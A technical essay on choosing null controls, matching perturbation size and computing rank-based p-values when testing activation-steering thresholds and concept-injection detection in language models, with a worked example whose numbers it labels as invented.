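In Gemma, 242 of the 500 concepts produced detection at least 32% of the time through the same group of gates, so the circuit does not have a separate cut-off for each concept. The researchers also tested the difference between two concept vectors, **a** − **b**, and its reverse, **b** − **a**. Both directions triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs in which each concept was easy to detect, compared with 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected concepts. Since opposite directions can both trigger detection, this again rules out a single direction that favours yes.

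All these directions come from concepts, so the results do not show how Gemma responds to random ones. If the carriers' preferred directions covered activation space evenly, every push of a given length would produce nearly the same combined activity in the carriers. Random vectors would then quieten the gates as easily as concept vectors, much as random pushes reached a collective threshold at similar norms in the example with many detectors. But the range from 0% to 97% across concepts suggests that the coverage is far from even. A random vector might therefore activate many carriers only weakly and have to be larger to quieten the gates. If Claude has a similar circuit, this would explain why random vectors had a higher threshold there.

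Results in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* also suggest that a perturbation's direction matters in addition to its size. In the paper's three models, 32 attention heads in the middle layers, called gates, influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two later heads help select the position. The paper compares concepts that the models located well with concepts they located poorly, at the same injection strength. The main change in the gates' input signals was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts, but the gates responded to that change 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly.

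If a long random vector made Gemma answer yes, it could be suppressing the same gates, so the result would not refute the circuit explanation. Returning the gates to their normal levels during a random injection would test whether it works this way. If the yes answers mostly disappeared, random and meaningful vectors would share the mechanism. If they remained, the random vectors would be producing them through another mechanism, such as a general shift in the logits.

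## Choosing null controls for a threshold claim

A reported threshold can be used to support claims of different strength. The weakest is that a threshold exists, meaning the response stays nearly flat and then rises steeply. A stronger claim is that the threshold is specific to the direction, so that most other directions have a higher threshold or none. The strongest is that a named component of the network produces the threshold. Each control rules out one false explanation, and these claims need different controls because they are open to different false explanations.

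| Control | False explanation it removes | Claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | The model responds this way without a push | All |
| Coherence check | The push broke the text, and the score counted the damage | All, if the readout is behaviour |
| Random base activation | The curve would start flat from any activation | Existence of a learned threshold |
| Untrained network | The architecture bends the curve without any learning | Existence of a learned threshold; component |
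| Isotropic direction of equal norm | Any push of this length does the same | Direction |
| Random-difference direction | Any push along the axes where activations vary most does the same | Direction |
| Another concept's vector | Any meaningful content does the same | Direction |
| Unrelated question | The push favours "yes" whatever the question | Direction, if the readout is a yes-or-no answer |
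| Fresh noise on each trial | One unusual random vector decided the comparison | Direction |

Testing whether a threshold exists doesn't require random directions. If every random direction has the same threshold as a joy vector, the threshold is still real but has nothing to do with joy. The main danger is mistaking an S-curve created by the softmax for a threshold, so the experimenter should check that the bend also appears in the log-odds or in a distance between activations.

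The other danger is broken text, which the usual checks can miss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered small models along SAE directions at many strengths. In some conditions, word variety fell to a third of its normal level, yet standard detectors for repeated loops and abnormal lengths flagged no broken outputs. One feature's apparent inverted-U response came entirely from the text breaking down. Adding a measure of word variety takes almost no effort.

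### Networks that cannot contain the mechanism

Random base activations and untrained networks test whether the curve depends on learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such controls for interpretability research in general. In one test, classifiers tried to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an early language model. They did much better than chance at every layer, but their results were statistically indistinguishable from those on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

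Random weights can also make a poor control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) rejected them as a control in a gradient-based test because gradients are orders of magnitude larger in a random network. Raw activation distances could also differ in scale, so a threshold study should divide each curve by its final value before comparing trained and untrained networks.

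Milder versions avoid some of this trouble. An experimenter can randomise a single block to test whether its learned weights matter, or use a checkpoint from early in training to help show when the threshold appeared.

### Lessons from control tasks

Researchers who train probes face a similar problem. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. It may succeed because the activations contain the property, or because the probe is flexible enough to memorise the answers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on random labels as well as real ones. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Random directions serve roughly the same purpose for a steering vector, since they show how much of its effect an arbitrary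 direction would also produce.

A control should keep any structure that could produce the result by itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position and used the same fitting procedure as the real probes. All 50 main probes beat this control. Random-difference directions follow the same principle by keeping the spread of real activations.

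A random control can also still contain what it is meant to exclude. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gave each distinct word a random part of speech, and its probe still reached 74% accuracy on these labels. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by the selectivity measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One likely reason for the 74% accuracy is that a word's random label is easy to recover from any activation that identifies the word. Sign-randomised steering vectors have a similar weakness, since some are near copies of the original.

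### Matching the size of the push

A comparison of thresholds depends on what the experimenter holds equal. There are good reasons to match directions by norm, covariance or effect on the model, but each method has a drawback.

Comparing perturbations at equal length (or equal angle) shows how their potency differs, which is necessary to support a claim about a low threshold. However, isotropic directions of equal length are unusually weak, so almost any vector built from real activations will have a stronger effect.

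Random-difference directions are a fairer control for covariance, but they can contain some of the concept. For example, if joy lies along one of the most variable axes of activation space, many random-difference directions will point partly towards or away from it.

A null direction that overlaps even modestly with the tested vector can reproduce much of its effect. Luo and colleagues grouped their 960 control directions by cosine similarity with the steering vector. Those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the steering vector's effect on average, and those with about 0.5 had 85%. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer and pool three kinds of control, but they are still a good reason to report the cosine between every null direction and the tested vector, which takes one line of linear algebra.

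*Downstream effect.* The experimenter can instead adjust the length of each push until all of them change the output equally. If κ is the chosen KL divergence on neutral prompts, **g** the gradient of the behaviour score and **F** the Fisher information matrix, then for small pushes

change in score ≈ √(2κ) × (**v**·**g**) / √(**v**ᵀ**Fv**)

The numerator measures how strongly the direction **v** acts on the behaviour, and the denominator measures how strongly it acts on the whole output. Matching κ therefore tests whether a vector is specific to the behaviour, and a vector that disturbs everything indiscriminately gains no advantage.

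Plotting against KL divergence hides differences in potency. Suppose the plateau ends at length 20 for a joy vector and at length 40 for a typical random direction, and the KL divergence is 0.1 at both points. The joy vector's threshold is half the random direction's when plotted against length, but both thresholds are 0.1 when plotted against KL divergence.

Effect matching also works poorly for a whole curve. Luo and colleagues matched each direction at a single KL divergence and caution that this sets one operating point and does not provide a scale of doses. A sweep would need a new search at every dose, and the matched lengths would still depend on the neutral prompts and the number of tokens measured. A claim about a low threshold should therefore rest on comparisons at equal norms or angles, with effect matching as a separate test of specificity.

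Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen instead matched their random controls to the geometry of the steered activation. On average, their pushes made activations about 1.5 times as long and left them with a cosine of 0.64 to the originals. In Qwen3-1.7B, suppressing three SAE features together filled 7 of 72 texts with placeholder words, compared with 6 of 2,400 texts under random directions. The random directions also removed about a third of the normal variety of words, so the comparison shows only that suppressing the features causes a particular kind of damage.

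### Ranking a direction against its nulls

Once the experimenter has a threshold for the joy vector and for many null directions, the simplest test is to rank them. If *m* is the number of nulls and *b* the number with a threshold at least as low as the joy vector's, then

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

This *p*-value is the probability that the joy vector would rank this low or lower if it were drawn in the same way as the *m* controls. Each of the *m* + 1 ranks would then be equally likely.

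Computing the p-value as *b*/*m* instead of (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) is a common mistake. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found it throughout the genomics literature. The ratio *b*/*m* estimates the share of nulls that do as well, but it ignores the error in that estimate. With 20 nulls, using *b*/*m* raises the false positive rate from the intended 5% to 9.5%.

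The number of nulls limits how strong the evidence can be. With 5 nulls, the smallest possible *p* is 1/6, or 0.17, so no result can pass a 5% test, which requires at least 19 nulls. Luo and colleagues compared their vector with three kinds of control, using 100 nulls of each kind. Because they corrected for the three comparisons, the smallest *p* they could reach was 3/101, or about 0.03. Their significance level was 0.01, so they increased the number of nulls to 320.

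Ranking a vector's effect among those of random directions is better than comparing it with only the strongest random direction, because a rank takes the number of draws into account. Pinto, who used at least five random directions per comparison, points out that the maximum of five draws overstates the effect of a random direction. This bias grows with the number of draws. For normally distributed effects, the largest of 5 is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 99 is 2.5 above it.

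A small *p*-value is evidence only against the specific null used to generate the control directions. Rejecting a null of random-difference directions is therefore more informative than rejecting one of isotropic directions, because the random-difference null is a more plausible alternative.

### A worked example with invented data

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter rotates an activation towards a joy vector in 5° steps from 0° to 90° and measures how far a late activation moves. The experimenter repeats this for 99 isotropic directions, 99 random-difference directions and 99 vectors for other concepts, using the same layer, token position and 40 prompts. For each direction, the experimenter fits a logistic curve to each prompt's data and takes the median EC50, steepness and ceiling across prompts.

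The joy vector has an EC50 of 38°, a slope of 0.44 per degree and a ceiling of 120. The median EC50 is 55° for isotropic directions, 46° for random-difference directions and 40° for other concepts. The table shows how many nulls have an EC50 at least as low, a slope at least as steep or a ceiling at least as high as the joy vector's.

| Joy vector | Isotropic | Random-difference | Other concepts |
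|---|---|---|---|
| EC50, 38° | 0 of 99, *p* = 0.01 | 3 of 99, *p* = 0.04 | 35 of 99, *p* = 0.36 |
| Steepness, 0.44 | 41 of 99, *p* = 0.42 | 37 of 99, *p* = 0.38 | 52 of 99, *p* = 0.53 |
| Ceiling, 120 | 1 of 99, *p* = 0.02 | 11 of 99, *p* = 0.12 | 44 of 99, *p* = 0.45 |

The steepness of the rise is ordinary by every comparison. About 40% of random directions produce a rise at least as steep, so the switch-like shape is not evidence of a mechanism for joy.

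The joy vector's EC50 is lower than that of every isotropic direction and nearly every random-difference direction, so the model is unusually sensitive to the joy vector. But about a third of the other concept vectors have an EC50 at least as low. These data would support the claim that concept vectors, including joy, end the plateau early, but not the claim that joy has a special threshold.

The *p*-value of 0.04 is also uncertain. Because 3 of the 99 random-difference directions matched the joy vector, the true share that match could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.6%. A second set of 99 might well give a *p*-value above 0.05. Running 999 nulls would narrow this range a lot, and the extra runs need no generated text.

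The table contains nine *p*-values, and an experimenter who would have counted any of them as a positive result has to correct for that. A simple correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. Reaching that level takes at least 179 nulls, so 99 are too few. The experimenter can avoid the problem by naming the EC50 as the main measure in advance and requiring it to beat both isotropic and random-difference directions.

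A direction can have a low EC50 even if its ceiling is so low that it has almost no effect. Suppose the three random-difference directions that match the joy vector on EC50 have ceilings of 25, 30 and 110. At 38° the joy vector has moved the late activation by 60, farther than the first two nulls move it at any angle. The experimenter could instead record the angle at which each curve reaches a distance of 60. If only one null reaches it by 38°, the *p*-value falls to 0.02. Either definition is reasonable, but the experimenter should choose one before seeing the results.

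Some nulls will never reach 60, even at 90°. The experimenter should keep them and rank their thresholds as "above 90°", since a rank test doesn't need an exact figure. Suppose 40 of the 99 random-difference directions never reach 60 and 3 reach it by 38°. Keeping all 99 gives *p* = 4/100, or 0.04. Dropping the 40 gives 4/60, or 0.07, because it removes the nulls whose curves looked least like the joy vector's.

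A curve that is still rising at the largest dose has no reliable EC50. Incomplete sweeps are common. Only one of 25 pairs of dose sweeps from Pinto's earlier work had enough doses around the midpoint to meet the rule Pinto later adopted. If the concept vector's own curve is incomplete, there is no threshold to test yet.

If 30 random-difference directions had matched the joy vector, it could mean that the vector is ordinary or that the test is too weak to detect a moderate difference. Luo and colleagues recommend adding directions with a known degree of alignment to the concept to measure how much alignment the test needs to succeed. They also ran a positive control, a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed all their comparisons in two models, so it is at least possible to pass the test.

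### Giving the nulls the same search

In the worked example, every direction used the same layer. In steering studies, researchers often choose the layer and strength that work best for the concept vector, which gives that vector an advantage over any null tested only at that setting.

Suppose an experimenter tries ten layers and reports the best one. If the vector were no better than random and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one layer passes a 5% test would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, though still above 5%.

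Actual searches are often larger than this. The full sweep of layers and strengths in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) takes 110 steered runs. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) starts with two layers and five strengths, scores the answers to five questions at each setting, and keeps the setting with the strongest effect among those with a coherence score of at least 75. It then tries finer steps around that setting. With only five questions per setting, the best score partly reflects luck.

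The remedy is to run the complete search for every null direction, keep each null's best result, and rank the concept vector's best result among them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used this logic to check how they selected SAE features. They shuffled texts between groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference across all features each time, so they could compare the observed maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data.

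Nulls need a matched search even when the experimenter tests on new prompts. New prompts remove luck specific to the original prompts, but a random direction can also be unusually potent at one layer for every prompt. If the experimenter picks the best layer for the concept vector and tests the nulls only there, the concept vector keeps the advantage of that choice. Raj's comparison has this limitation, but Kirtane and Huang's does not.

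At 110 runs per direction, a full search over 99 nulls takes 10,890 runs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* ranks layers with a geometric score before any steering, which can reduce this number. In one setup, the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement with 5 runs instead of 110. But a layer chosen from the concept vector's geometry still favours that vector over the nulls. Fixing one layer in advance for all directions is fairer and takes less compute, but may miss the layer where the effect is largest.

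### What counts as one observation

An experiment with 99 random directions and 40 prompts produces 3,960 curves, but not 3,960 independent observations. The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. The experimenter needs many prompts to show that the joy vector's threshold holds across prompts, and many random directions to show that this threshold is lower than that of a random direction.

Suppose thresholds vary by 6° from one random direction to another and by 12° from one prompt to another. Testing one random direction on 1,000 prompts gives a precise threshold for that direction, but that threshold is typically about 6° away from the average across random directions. Testing 20 directions on 50 different prompts each also takes 1,000 sweeps and reduces the typical error to about 1.4°.

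A claim that concept vectors in general have low thresholds must be tested on many concepts, and a claim about language models in general must be tested on many models. Pinto fitted eight comparisons in six models but treated the sample size as six, because two behaviours in the same model are not independent evidence.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared two abilities across 24 prompting conditions. Each condition paired one of four descriptions of the injection with one of six documents, so conditions that shared a document were related. They therefore shuffled whole descriptions and whole documents, using all 17,280 possible orders, and obtained *p* = 0.007 for a correlation of 0.68.

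To fit an EC50 for a random direction, the experimenter has to keep that direction fixed while the dose changes, then repeat the sweep with other directions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead drew a new direction for every concept and every repetition. That is a good way to estimate the average effect of random perturbations, but it cannot give the threshold of any single direction.

Averaging the null curves before fitting them makes random directions look less switch-like than they are. Suppose the curve for every isotropic direction in the worked example rises through the middle 80% of its range within 10°, as the joy vector's does, but the midpoints vary with a standard deviation of 6°. The average curve then takes about 18.5° to make the same rise. An experimenter who compared the joy vector with this average would conclude that its threshold is unusually sharp, even though every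 individual null is just as sharp.

Taking the median response at each dose causes less trouble. If all the curves have the same shape and differ only in their midpoints, the median curve keeps that shape. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot this median for ten random directions, but their plot does not show how much the ten vary. A threshold test should therefore fit each direction separately and rank the fitted values.

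### Testing a named component

To test whether a specific component produces a threshold, the experimenter has to change that component and compare how this affects the curve for the concept vector and the curves for random directions.

Comparing how much disabling a component shifts each EC50 would distinguish a dedicated mechanism from a broad one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that disabling an MLP block raises the joy vector's EC50 from 38° to 60° but raises the median for random-difference directions only from 46° to 48°. The block then matters much more for the joy vector than for a typical random-difference direction. If that median rose to 70° instead, the block would contribute to a general threshold that the joy vector happens to cross early.

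Tests of components need their own null controls, because disabling almost any large part of a network changes its output. If experimenters pick 200 features for their influence on the answer, they should also disable other sets of 200, found by an equally thorough search, and rank the resulting shifts. The study of gate features in Gemma 3 27B used the 200 features that most favoured "yes" as one such set.

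Backup pathways can hide a component's role. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output turns on if either unit is on. Disabling A doesn't change the output, so A seems irrelevant, but disabling B and keeping A doesn't change it either, so A seems to explain everything. Switching A on while the input is off turns the output on, which reveals A's contribution. In a threshold experiment, an unchanged curve after disabling one component is weak evidence that the component plays no part. The experimenter should also disable suspected components together and activate each one without the perturbation.
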